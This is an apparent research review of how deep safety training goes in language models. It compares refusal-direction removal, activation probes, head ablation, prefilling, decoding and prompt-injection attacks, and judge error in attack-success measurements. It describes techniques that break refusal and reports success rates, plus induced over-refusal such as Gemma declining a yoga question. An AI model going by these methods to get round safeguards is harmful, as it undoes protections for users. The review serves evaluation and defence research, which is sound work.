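The best-known result on concentration comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find a refusal direction. Removing this direction at every layer and token eliminated most refusals. Adding it to the activations caused refusals of harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

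One small change undoes the safety training, which seems to fit the idea that the training is shallow. But the change acts on every token of the answer, including the late ones, so the finding is weak evidence of how many tokens deep the training reaches. Later work also found that the activations that distinguish harmful requests are not always the ones that produce a refusal.

### Detecting harm after refusal has failed

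*Any-Depth Alignment* reports the clearest disagreement between a probe and behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to answer harmful requests at length and used the openings of its answers as prefixes. They counted a response as a refusal if a typical refusal phrase appeared in the 50 tokens after the prefix. With 25-token prefixes, the refusal rate on AdvBench fell from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often, but its refusal rate was still less than 25% with 100-token prefixes.

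The probe read the activations at the turn-opening tokens that the method inserts into an answer. It flagged nearly all the harmful text in every open-weight model tested, with prefixes of up to 2,500 tokens. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens.

| Method | AdvBench (%) | JailbreakBench (%) | HEx-PHI (%) | StrongREJECT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, ordinary model | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
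| Refusals after recovery training | 58.1 | 56.0 | 47.0 | 61.3 |
| Refusals after inserting the turn-opening tokens | 90.8 | 85.0 | 79.2 | 93.6 |
| Harm flagged by the probe | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |

With the tokens inserted, Gemma usually stopped and refused without any retraining, which shows that the model can act on the information. The insertion worked less well on a DeepSeek model, although the probe still detected nearly everything. A probe can therefore find harm in a model that would seldom refuse even with the tokens inserted.

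The probe may have done well partly by picking up one model's writing style. Its harmful training examples and the test prefixes came from a jailbroken GPT model, while its harmless examples came from other collections. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also worked when jailbreak prompts led the tested models to write harmful text themselves. It cut the average success rate of four such attacks on Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%.

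The turn-opening tokens do not normally appear in the middle of an answer, so the probe measures what the model computes when someone inserts them. It is therefore misleading to say that the signal "persists" through a long answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* supports this distinction with a small analysis of Gemma 2. Several internal features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful passage and became active at the inserted tokens. The tool that extracted these features was trained on the base model, so it matches the aligned model imperfectly, but the result suggests that the model computes at least part of the signal afresh from the preceding text.

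Fine-tuning can also make probe results and behaviour disagree. In a Gemma-2-9B model with recovery training, 50 training steps on harmless instructions reduced the refusal rate after a 100-token prefix from 90% to 10%. In the ordinary Gemma model, the probe still flagged over 99% of the harmful text after 1,000 such steps. Probe accuracy would therefore be a poor guide to how much refusal a model has lost.

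### Why another study found a fading signal

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Align in Depth*, a preprint later retitled *Bleeding Pathways*. They trained probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct at each layer and each token of its answers, using dialogues from three jailbreaks. The probes became less accurate as harmful text accumulated. The decline began roughly where the answers turned from preamble to usable content, after about 16 tokens for one jailbreak, 44 for another and 187 for the third.

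The two studies differ in the token position where they read activations, the layers they use and the text they compare. Token position is the best explanation for their opposite trends, because *Any-Depth Alignment* tested it directly, using the same data and the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B at two positions. As the text grew longer, harmful and harmless cases separated more clearly at the inserted tokens but, as Zhang and colleagues would predict, became more mixed at the last token of the answer. This comparison used a two-dimensional map of the activations, which can hide a boundary that exists in the full space, so it is stronger evidence about the trend than about how much information remains.

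The choice of layer explains much less. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, probes on the inserted tokens outperformed probes on the answer's own tokens at every layer and were nearly perfect across a wide band of middle layers. Zhang and colleagues also examined every layer of the original model.

Differences in data probably explain some of the gap in overall accuracy. Zhang and colleagues rewrote each harmful request as a harmless one with similar wording, put both through the same jailbreak and compared the answers. Telling those answers apart is harder than what *Any-Depth Alignment* tested, which was telling a jailbroken GPT model's text from unrelated harmless conversations. Zhang and colleagues also started from only 520 harmful requests, whereas *Any-Depth Alignment* pooled 600,000 training examples from different points in the answers. A probe with thousands of weights is hard to fit well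 on so few cases. The missing experiment is a probe on inserted turn-opening tokens in Zhang's matched dialogues, which would show how much of the near-perfect accuracy remains in a harder comparison.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the tokens of answers to jailbreak prompts carry some information about harm. But they computed the direction for this signal from an average over the first 32 tokens of each answer, and for each type of attack they plotted the token where the signal was strongest. These results are therefore compatible with a probe that does worse later in the answer.

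### Recognising harm and refusing it

When researchers write that a model recognises harm, they mean that its activations differ between harmful and harmless text. Chua and colleagues distinguished this difference from the one associated with refusal. Following earlier work, they computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request and a refusal direction at the tokens between the request and the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. Intervening on one would therefore affect the other in the middle of the network but could leave it almost unchanged near the end.

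Successful jailbreaks differed in how they affected the harmfulness and refusal directions. Prompts that give the model a persona suppressed refusal but left harmfulness active. PAIR, which rewrites the request, did the reverse, and CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, suppressed both. Once the model began its response, both signals returned strongly for the persona prompts and PAIR, but only moderately for CodeAttack.

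In the PAIR result, the refusal direction was active before the answer began, but the model complied anyway. This is hard to explain if that direction alone decides whether the model refuses. Chua and colleagues suggest that the later rise in both signals comes too late to change the answer, but this leaves open why the model complied despite the earlier refusal signal.

They also trained models to activate both directions together on harmful inputs. This is better evidence than the projections because they trained a comparison model on the same data without the part of the objective that linked the directions. The average attack success rate over four prompt attacks fell from 43.0% to 15.7% in the comparison model and to 9.2% in the linked model. The linked model refused only 3.5% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 23.9% for the comparison model, so a general tendency to refuse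 more cannot explain its lower attack success rate. Qwen-2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

The training had little effect on CodeAttack, whose attack success rate on Llama fell from 35.0% to 29.0%. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the weak harm signal in such prompts, which gave the training little to strengthen. Further fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples also removed the protection. Linking recognition to refusal can therefore help a model resist attack prompts without making it resistant to tampering.

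Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found a similar separation in attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. They collected harmful requests that a model refused when asked directly but answered under a jailbreak, 176 pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B. They measured how much each head contributed to the refusal direction. In Llama-3, jailbreaks suppressed 21 heads, mostly in the early layers, and strengthened the contribution of 17 others, mostly in the middle layers. In Llama-2, they suppressed 20 heads and strengthened the contribution of 19.

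Disturbing eight of the suppressed heads raised the ASR on plain harmful requests from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. Disturbing even 20 or 21 randomly chosen heads raised it only to 4.0% and 10.2%, respectively. Yin and colleagues call this ablation, but they pushed the heads' outputs away from refusal instead of just removing their contribution. The result therefore shows that disturbing a few heads is enough to break refusal, but not that refusal would fail without them.

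The evidence that harm-related features persist comes from a separate measurement, made during jailbreaks and not while the eight heads were disturbed. Under jailbreaks, average activation in the middle layers was 56% of its level for plain harmful requests in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3. Suppressing the strengthened heads lowered it further, by 18% and 14%. A weakened but substantial signal remained, which agrees with *HARC*'s finding that safety-related activity can continue while a model complies. However, this signal was activity along the refusal direction, while *HARC* measured a separate harmfulness direction.

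### Whether internal measures rank models

Most of these results compare prompts, tokens or interventions within one model. They can show that information about harm is present when refusal fails, but ranking models requires one comparable score for each. Testers usually fit a new probe to each model, with its own direction and threshold, so the score is the best separation available in that model. If every model contains enough information for near-perfect separation, the scores will hardly differ, even if the models behave very differently. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, for example, the probe scored close to 100% both on models that usually refused after the insertion and on the DeepSeek model.

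A very strong correlation may not apply to differences between models. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) kept the attack fixed and varied the unrelated context around it. Across contexts, the average position of the activations along a learned axis correlated at 0.94 with the ASR. This is a real prediction, because the probe was trained to predict success on single requests, not the average ASR for each context. But the correlation compares contexts within a model, and two models could both show it while differing greatly in their average ASR.

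Yin and colleagues provide data for a small comparison across models. They compared two ways of detecting harmful prompts: using internal signals, and treating each model's own refusal as the detector. Both columns give F1 averaged over ten datasets. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with missed harmful prompts and false alarms.

| Model | Refusal as detector | Internal signals as detector |
|---|---|---|
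| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.519 | 0.798 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.514 | 0.816 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.470 | 0.847 |

The rank correlation between the columns is about -0.13. Without Llama-3-8B, which comes first in both, it would be about -0.81. Seven models from three developers are too few to establish a negative relation, and refusal F1 is not quite the same as resistance to attack. But if a general level of safety determined both columns, they should have shown some agreement. The internal signals did better than refusal in every model, so the lack of agreement doesn't mean they were useless as detectors.

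Concentration has a similar problem. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from six models and reported the results alongside those of prompt attacks. With the models' default system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation), the ASR after removal was 78% to 84% for three Qwen models and 4% to 23% for three Llama-2 models. PAIR, one of the prompt attacks, had an ASR of 52% to 58% on the Qwen models and 8% to 15% on the Llama-2 models. The rank correlation between removal and PAIR is about 0.72, but almost all of it comes from the gap between the two families.

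When Arditi and colleagues left out the system prompt, the ASR after removal rose to between 61% and 80% for Llama-2 and stayed between 75% and 79% for Qwen. The measure then barely distinguished the two families, and Llama-2-7B had the highest ASR of all six models. They did not repeat PAIR without the system prompt, so this isn't a clean test of prediction, but it shows that a ranking by concentration can depend on text outside the user's request.

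No published study appears to rank a large set of models by the smallest disturbance that breaks refusal. Such a ranking would need a common scale. In Yin's measurements, the middle-layer activations for plain harmful requests averaged 0.397 in Llama-2 and 0.0086 in Llama-3, so the same absolute change could be minor in Llama-2 and very large in Llama-3. The closest substitute for this ranking is the success rate of an attack on activations.

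Zhang and colleagues report a disagreement between an activation attack and a prompt attack on models trained with Circuit Breakers, a method that changes the activations produced by harmful dialogues. The activation attack succeeded 59.2% of the time on the trained Llama-3-8B and never on the trained Llama-2-7B. The prompt attack, which optimises long strings, succeeded 81.0% of the time on Llama-3 and 94.4% on Llama-2. Llama-2 therefore looks far more robust than Llama-3 under the activation attack but slightly less robust under the prompt attack. The comparison between the two models is weak, partly because Zhang and colleagues trained the Llama-2 version themselves and took the Llama-3 version from the method's developers.

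Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, made a much larger comparison, but of pairs of models. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 models. They measured similarity by embedding 10,000 harmless prompts in each model and checking how often two models placed the same prompts close together. When similarity was high, a prompt's strength against one model always predicted fairly well whether it would succeed against the other. Because this measure is symmetric, it can help predict whether two models will fail on the same prompts, but not which of them will fail more often.

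The most direct test of ranking is by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*. They gave more than 40 models an internal safety score and compared the resulting order with the models' results under 20 attack strategies. For each model, they traced how activations moved over the course of a dialogue and measured the angles at which they turned away from a region typical of harmless conversation. They then calculated how far the distributions of these angles differed between types of dialogue. If S(X, Y) is that difference, the score is

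½ · S(J, B) / S(P, B) + ½ · min S(J, R) / max S(J, R)

where J stands for jailbreak dialogues, B for harmless ones, P for plain harmful requests and R for jailbreak dialogues with an ideal refusal written in. The minimum and maximum are over stages of the dialogue. A high score means that jailbreaks look distinct from harmless dialogue, relative to plain harmful requests, and that the difference from ideal refusals stays steady.

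Lin and colleagues found strong agreement between the two rankings, with a Kendall's tau that was nearly perfect within selected groups of models and fell somewhat as they added more. This is the best available evidence that activations can be used to rank models, and it deserves more weight than even many probes fitted to single models. However, they seem to have developed and tested the score on the same pool of models. The internal score also used jailbreak dialogues, so the agreement may partly reflect how models respond to that kind of attack, and it isn't evidence about prefilling or fine-tuning.

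Internal scores can also badly misrank individual models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged about 87 out of 100 for safety across the 21 tests in the appendix, one of which involved no attack, while Llama-2-13B-Chat averaged about 83. Yet their internal scores were 0.16 and 1.08 respectively, which would suggest that Llama-2-13B-Chat was much safer.

The internal ranking also depends on the dialogues used. When Lin and colleagues switched to a different set of jailbreaks, the new ranking of models correlated with the old one at 0.72 on average. Changing the harmless conversations gave a correlation of 0.70. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) also found poorer separation when the harmless prompts sounded more like harmful ones. *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)* (2025) proposes another score, based on how safe and unsafe answers cluster in the activations. That score would need the same checks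 before anyone used it to rank models.

Lin and colleagues' score may be more useful for following one model through training than for ranking models from different developers, because it then avoids most of the differences in scale and geometry that complicate such rankings. They trained some versions of a single base model to give safer answers and others to give harmful ones. In 74% of the safety runs, the separation between jailbreaks and ideal refusals changed before the refusal rate did, by a median of 4.4 steps.

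## How much of the disagreement is measurement error

The changes in Lin and colleagues' internal ranking show that a measure may not agree fully even with itself. Such a measure can't be expected to agree perfectly with another test, even if both reflect the same property. Weak agreement between depth tests is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well each test agrees with itself.

### How noise lowers a correlation

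Psychometricians call the effect of noise on a correlation attenuation, and a standard formula gives its size:

r_observed = r_true × √(R₁R₂)

Here r_true is the correlation that the two tests would have without noise, and R₁ and R₂ are their reliabilities, each measured as the correlation between two runs of the same test. If two tests with reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 agree perfectly apart from noise, their observed correlation will be √0.42, or about 0.65. If their observed correlation were instead 0.3, the true correlation would be about 0.46, and noise would account for less than a quarter of the shortfall from perfect agreement.

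The formula for correcting attenuation assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. If the same judge misreads a model's style in both tests, the shared error can raise the correlation instead of lowering it. The correction removes the effect of noise, but not the effect of test-specific strengths (the s term in the equation for test scores), which are separate from depth. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations.

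Reliability depends on how much the models differ as well as on the test. With 100 independent requests and a true attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points. If the models' true ASRs have a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability is 20²/(20² + 4²), or 0.96. If the standard deviation is 4 points, the reliability is 0.5. The same test can therefore be very reliable for a mix of models from careful and careless developers, but poor at ranking the models from careful developers.

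### Scores near zero and near 100%

A model with a true ASR of 1% has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of scoring zero on 100 requests. A tester would need about 300 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. If one model has a true ASR of 1% and another has 2%, a test with 100 requests will put them in the right order only 61% of the time. They will tie 21% of the time, and the less safe model will look safer 18% of the time.

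When nearly every model scores close to 0% or 100%, the test is saturated. It can't rank models that tie at zero, and most of the remaining differences are noise. The test's reliability is therefore low, and its scores can't correlate strongly with anything.

Struppek and colleagues' survey of prefilling found rates of harmful answers near both 0% and 100%. Without a prefix, they put each of 179 harmful requests to eight recent Qwen3 models 115 times, and six of the models gave a harmful answer to three requests or fewer. With all 23 kinds of prefix available, nearly all the large models gave harmful answers to close to 100% of requests. The main exception was Qwen3-Next Thinking, at 75%.

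Saturation also weakens the survey's finding that larger models are no more resistant to prefilling. Struppek and colleagues based this finding on an attacker with all 23 kinds of prefix. Across seven older Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, this attacker's ASR ranged only from 90% to 98%, so any effect of size would be hard to see. The ASR of the most effective single kind of prefix varied more, falling from 82% for the smallest model to 53% for the one with 30 billion parameters, then returning to 82% for the one with 32 billion. This supports the claim that size has no consistent effect, but it hardly shows that the models are equally vulnerable.

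### Two versions of one prefilling test

The choice of prefix can change a score more than the choice of model. Adapting the generic affirmative prefix to the request raised its average attack success rate (ASR) from 19.6% to 47.1%. Some prefix types worked well only on particular models. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) found in *Sockpuppetting* that trying three simple prefixes instead of one raised the ASR by up to 38 points.

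The survey also lets us check whether two versions of the prefilling test rank models alike. Struppek and colleagues tested the seven older Qwen3 models with the prefix at the start of the reasoning stage and again with the reasoning stage skipped. They scored every answer with two judge models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Their published figures for each model's most effective kind of prefix give the following rank correlations between the two versions.

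| How an answer counts as harmful | 179 ClearHarm requests | 313 StrongREJECT requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard says so | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Both judges say so | -0.22 | -0.55 |

The correlation between the two placements is moderately positive with one judge but negative when both judges have to agree. Seven models are too few to show that any of these correlations differs from zero, but the same pattern appears with both sets of requests.

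For two of these models, a clear reversal in ranking was an artifact of the scoring rule. Under the two-judge rule on ClearHarm, the smallest model had a higher ASR than the 14-billion-parameter model when the prefix opened the reasoning stage (82% against 55%), but a lower one when the reasoning stage was skipped (77% against 89%). This isn't sampling noise, because the standard errors of these differences are only 4 to 5 points and the reversal happened again on StrongREJECT. However, when GPT-OSS-Safeguard judged alone, the larger model had the higher ASR in all four comparisons.

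The rule may matter so much because some answers contain both harmful content and a refusal. When a prefix opened the reasoning stage, successful attacks usually produced harmful content in the reasoning, and the model often refused afterwards. Struppek and colleagues counted such answers as harmful. Two judges might well score them differently, though nobody has tested whether this caused the disagreement.

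### How much depends on the judge

The two-judge rule also affects one of the survey's main conclusions, that Qwen3-Next Thinking resists prefilling better than most models. With the most effective kind of prefix, its ASR was 87.7% according to GPT-OSS-Safeguard and 97.2% according to Qwen3Guard, but only 32.4% when both judges had to count the same answer as a success. The Instruct version of the model, which doesn't have a separate reasoning stage, scored 88.8% and 99.4% with the individual judges and still 87.2% with both. The gap between the two versions is therefore 55 points under the combined rule, compared with at most 2.2 points under either judge alone.

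Struppek and colleagues checked some answers by hand and found a few errors, which they think did not affect the overall trends. The errors may not affect their claim that prefilling works on every model, but ranking the models requires more accurate scores.

Human labels give a better idea of how often judges err. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judging methods on two sets of answers that people had already labelled. Five of the methods prompt a general language model, and Mu used the same model for all five so that only the procedures differed. On the first set, which had 400 answers and included refusals, F1 ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. The best method, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer addresses each one. The worst, from JailbreakBench, asks for a single overall verdict. The JADES team created this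 first set, so the set's definition of success may suit JADES, but JADES also came first on the other set.

The second set had 330 answers, all from GPT-4o mini and none of them refusals. People had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench method was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were successes by the human labels. The published rates imply 30 false alarms and 18 misses for JailbreakBench, and 10 and 6 for JADES. Because these errors mostly cancelled out, the overall ASRs were similar, at 25.8% for JailbreakBench and 23.3% for JADES, compared with 22.1% from the human labels. The errors might not cancel for another model, because one that often gives evasive but harmless answers could produce many more false alarms than misses.

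*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse performance. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from four models under five attacks. The human raters considered only 1,437 of them harmful. The researchers then balanced the sample between harmful and harmless answers and tested four other judges on it. Accuracy varied with the model, attack and topic, and was often close to chance.

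These results don't contradict Mu's. A sample of flagged answers leaves out the plain refusals that judges find easy and includes many answers that one judge has already misclassified. Judges can therefore be near chance on such a sample but more accurate across everything a model writes. Their low accuracy on flagged answers does make attacks that keep sampling until a judge flags something especially hard to score.

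Decoding tests have this problem too. Suppose a perfectly safe model answers each request at 49 different settings, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per request is 1 − 0.99⁴⁹, so the model's ASR would be about 39%. A prefilling test that takes one answer per request would give the same model an ASR of 1%. The two tests would appear to disagree about the model's safety, even though it gave no harmful answers in either.

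### When two attack success rates are comparable

An ASR estimates an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which requests matter, what the attacker can do, and how several attempts at one request combine into a single result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two ASRs are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR estimates its probability accurately (measurement validity).

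One paper compared two attacks on Llama-2-13B-Chat and reported attack success rates of 89% for changing the decoding settings and 31% for adversarial suffixes. A later paper found that this comparison lacked conceptual coherence. The decoding attack drew eight answers at each of 49 settings and kept the most harmful-looking of the 392, whereas the suffix attack had one answer per request. A request that gets a harmful answer only 1% of the time will get at least one in 392 attempts 98% of the time. The two rates therefore don't show which attack is more effective.

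Chouldechova and colleagues then separated the effect of the settings from that of repetition. They gave 100 requests to the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 and drew 49 answers to each at every setting. The ASR for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose as the settings allowed more variety. More varied sampling lowered the chance of harm for many requests but raised it slightly for others where it had been almost zero, and over repeated attempts those small chances produced harmful answers.

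This matters for depth because Qi and colleagues' decoding test uses the same protocol. Suppose one model always answers a fifth of harmful requests and never answers the rest, while another answers any harmful request 20% of the time. Both have an ASR of 20% with one attempt, but with 49 attempts the first model's ASR is still 20% and the second's is almost 100%. A decoding test and a single-answer test could therefore rank models differently even if neither had any noise.

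Even with identical procedures, a judge can violate measurement validity. If α is a model's true ASR, the expected ASR according to the judge is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true ASR of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but its expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of harmless ones from the first model, and 90% and 30% from the second.

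Adding requests would make both figures more precise without making them more accurate. What helps is a sample of human labels for each model, because a tester who knows both error rates can solve for the true value:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both models in the example. Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier report that two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

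Poorly chosen requests can also cause measurement error. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities used in a large jailbreak study. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of them. A model that helpfully answered all ten would have looked unsafe on that part of the test.

### The harmless half of a probe test

Internal measures can avoid using a judge, but they need harmless text for comparison. A probe's accuracy therefore depends on how different the harmless examples are from the harmful ones.

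*What Intermediate Layers Know* provides a direct test with a score that needs no trained probe. The researchers estimated each model's uncertainty about the next token at a middle layer as the model processed a prompt, then counted how often that uncertainty moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over three sets of harmful prompts.

| Model | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
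|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

Of the three models, Gemma separated harmful from harmless prompts worst when the prompts were ordinary, but best when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones. In the second case, all three models were below chance, so they tended to score the harmless prompts as more harmful. Sampling error can't plausibly explain a drop from 0.94 to 0.35. The change in order is less certain, because the gap between Gemma and the other two was only about 0.09.

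The score probably doesn't measure safety training, because the Llama and Gemma versions listed in the paper are base models. A high AUROC in a base model must reflect something learned in pretraining, such as the typical form of a harmful request.

A test can also saturate because the comparison is too easy. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how spread out attention was at each layer of nine Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. At the best layers, this measure separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC approaching 1. But the harmless examples were school mathematics problems, which differ from harmful requests in topic, vocabulary and format. Dang and colleagues used the result to choose which layer to monitor, and it may be adequate for that. It would be of little use for ranking models, because the highest scores barely differ and a model could score that high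 just by distinguishing mathematics from other text.

### Separating noise from real disagreement

Sampling noise could explain a moderate correlation between two tests with modest reliability. It could also explain almost any ordering of models whose ASRs are within a few points of zero or 100%. For instance, *ShallowDefend*'s sampling test could not rank its trained models because they almost never complied. Noise that is independent between tests can't make a positive true correlation negative on average, but with seven or eight models the measured correlation can easily be negative by chance.

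Noise can't explain a very large difference on one test between models that are almost equal on another. For example, the fail-closed versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B differ by nearly 80 points under prefilling. The standard error of that difference would be at most 10 points, even with only 50 requests per model. A systematic error is harder to rule out, as the reversal between the two Qwen3 models shows. A large reversal should count as evidence about the models only if it also appears with another judge and another version of each test.

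Few benchmarks collect the data needed to estimate measurement error. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without a confidence interval, and that few researchers run a test more than once. A study that compares depth tests would need to repeat several parts of each measurement on every model.

| Possible source of disagreement | What to repeat |
|---|---|
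| Chance in sampling answers | The same requests with fresh answers |
| Choice of requests | The test on a second, independent set |
| Version of the test | Prefilling with other prefixes and placements; probes with other harmless text |
| Judge | Scoring with a second judge, plus human labels for a sample from each model |
| Chance in fine-tuning | The whole training run with a new random seed and data order |

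Fine-tuning tests need repeated fine-tuning runs, because researchers can't tell how another run would have turned out by sampling new answers from a single fine-tuned copy. They could then compare the correlation between different tests with the correlation between versions of one test. If two versions of a prefilling test correlate at 0.60 and prefilling correlates with fine-tuning at 0.55, there is little reason to conclude from the lower figure that fine-tuning measures a different property.

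Averaging repeated runs is another way to check how much of the disagreement is noise. If one run has reliability R, the average of k independent runs has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). Four runs would raise reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 to about 0.90 and 0.86. If noise were the only reason two such tests disagreed, their observed correlation should rise from 0.65 to about 0.88. If it stayed near 0.65, the tests would be measuring at least partly different things or making different systematic errors.

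## Predicting resistance to jailbreaks

A depth test that measures several things at once would still be useful if it predicted how well models resist attacks. The main attacks to consider are jailbreaks that rewrite the request, because anyone with a chat window can try them. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak methods, assumes an attacker who can neither prefill the model's answer nor fine-tune its weights. That assumption also suits a study of prediction, because it keeps the depth tests separate from the outcome they are supposed to predict.

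### What counts as resistance

The easiest way to measure resistance is to try a fixed set of prompt templates that worked on earlier models. Automated search composes new prompts for each model, guided by the model's gradients or previous answers. Researchers and developers also ask people, called red-teamers, to jailbreak a model, which they usually do by talking to it and changing tactics as they go. The most realistic measure is an attack on a deployed product, including any filters that its provider runs on requests and answers.

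Filters can block an answer that the model would otherwise give. Two products built on the same model could therefore differ in their resistance to jailbreaks, and no one could predict the difference by testing the model alone.

Even without filters, the attack success rate depends heavily on the attacker. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, ran six automated attacks on a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model trained with Circuit Breakers. At least one of these attacks worked on 8.3% of requests, whereas experienced red-teamers succeeded on 51.7%. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against Circuit Breakers and reached a 100% success rate on requests from the same benchmark.

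Nasr and colleagues also compared a fixed attack with automated search on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. They tested four models, each with no defence and with each of seven defences, for a total of 32 combinations. In 12 of these, the fixed attack never succeeded, but search succeeded 47% to 89% of the time. A score of zero on the fixed attack was therefore a poor guide to how often a better attack would work. The fixed attack was more useful for ranking the combinations, with a rank correlation of about 0.75 between the two sets of results. However, the 32 combinations are not independent, because each model appears in eight of them.

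Most studies still use templates or automated search, mainly because human red-teamers are expensive. Li and colleagues estimate that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks. Red-teamers also vary in skill, so a second team may get different results from the same model. Deployed products are harder still to study, because a provider can change its filters at any time. Relying on automated attacks, however, leaves multi-turn jailbreaks undertested. Only five of the 34 jailbreak methods catalogued by Xu and colleagues use several turns of conversation, but Li's red-teamers used more than one turn in about 92% of their successful attacks on harmful requests.

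A tester must also choose whether to measure the level of harm under attack or the loss of safety the attack causes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures the loss, comparing a model's safety under single-turn jailbreaks with its score on an ordinary safety benchmark. If attacks raise one model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 20% and another's from 15% to 25%, the first model is safer under attack but has lost more safety. The loss is closer to what depth means, but most studies of prediction use the level.

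### Three cheap predictors of an expensive attack

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a quick test could replace a slow, compute-intensive set of attacks for predicting how well different models resist jailbreaks. The study used 33 open models, nearly all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and 300 harmful requests.

The outcome measure combined six attacks. Five were automated searches or generators (AmpleGCG, AutoDAN, BEAST, GCG and PAIR), and the sixth was a collection of human-written templates. Together, the attacks made 727 attempts at each request, and a request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. An attempt succeeded only if two judge models both flagged the answer. The study included more than seven million attempts.

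The three predictors were direct prompting, a prefilling test and an embedding-space attack. For direct prompting and prefilling, the model gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next token. In the prefilling test, each answer began with the affirmative opening that the dataset supplies for that request. The table gives each predictor's computing time per request and its correlation with the combined attacks across model families.

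| Predictor | Access needed | Time per request | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Ordinary use | About 1 second | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Prefilling | Start of the answer | About 1 second | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Embedding-space attack | Weights | About 5 seconds | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Beyer and colleagues do not say in the text which test produced each of the two lower pairs of coefficients. But they conclude that prefilling is generally inferior to the other two tests, so the lowest pair is almost certainly from prefilling. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.83 means that direct prompting ordered about 92% of model pairs correctly, compared with about 81% for prefilling.

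The combined attacks took 1,731 seconds per request on one Nvidia H100 chip, or roughly 4,800 hours for the whole study. If red-teamers spent 30 minutes on each request, the limit that Li and colleagues set, they would need about as many hours of skilled work.

Direct prompting ranked the models well but estimated their vulnerability poorly. Its ASR was generally below 5%, except for models that the combined attacks broke almost every time. A model with a 2% ASR under direct prompting could therefore be far more vulnerable under attack. Prefilling and the embedding-space attack had a more nearly linear relation to the outcome, so they are better suited to estimating it.

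Because these rates are so low, direct prompting needs many requests to avoid ties at zero. In Beyer's data, the embedding-space attack ranked models better with fewer than 50 requests, and direct prompting did better with about 50 or more. Beyer and colleagues expect safer models to require more requests.

They got similar results within a single model family, variants of Llama-3-8B, where direct prompting ranked models at least as well as the other tests did. They also saved checkpoints while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Circuit Breakers. According to the text, direct prompting ranked these checkpoints significantly better, but according to the figure's caption, all three predictors had similar correlations.

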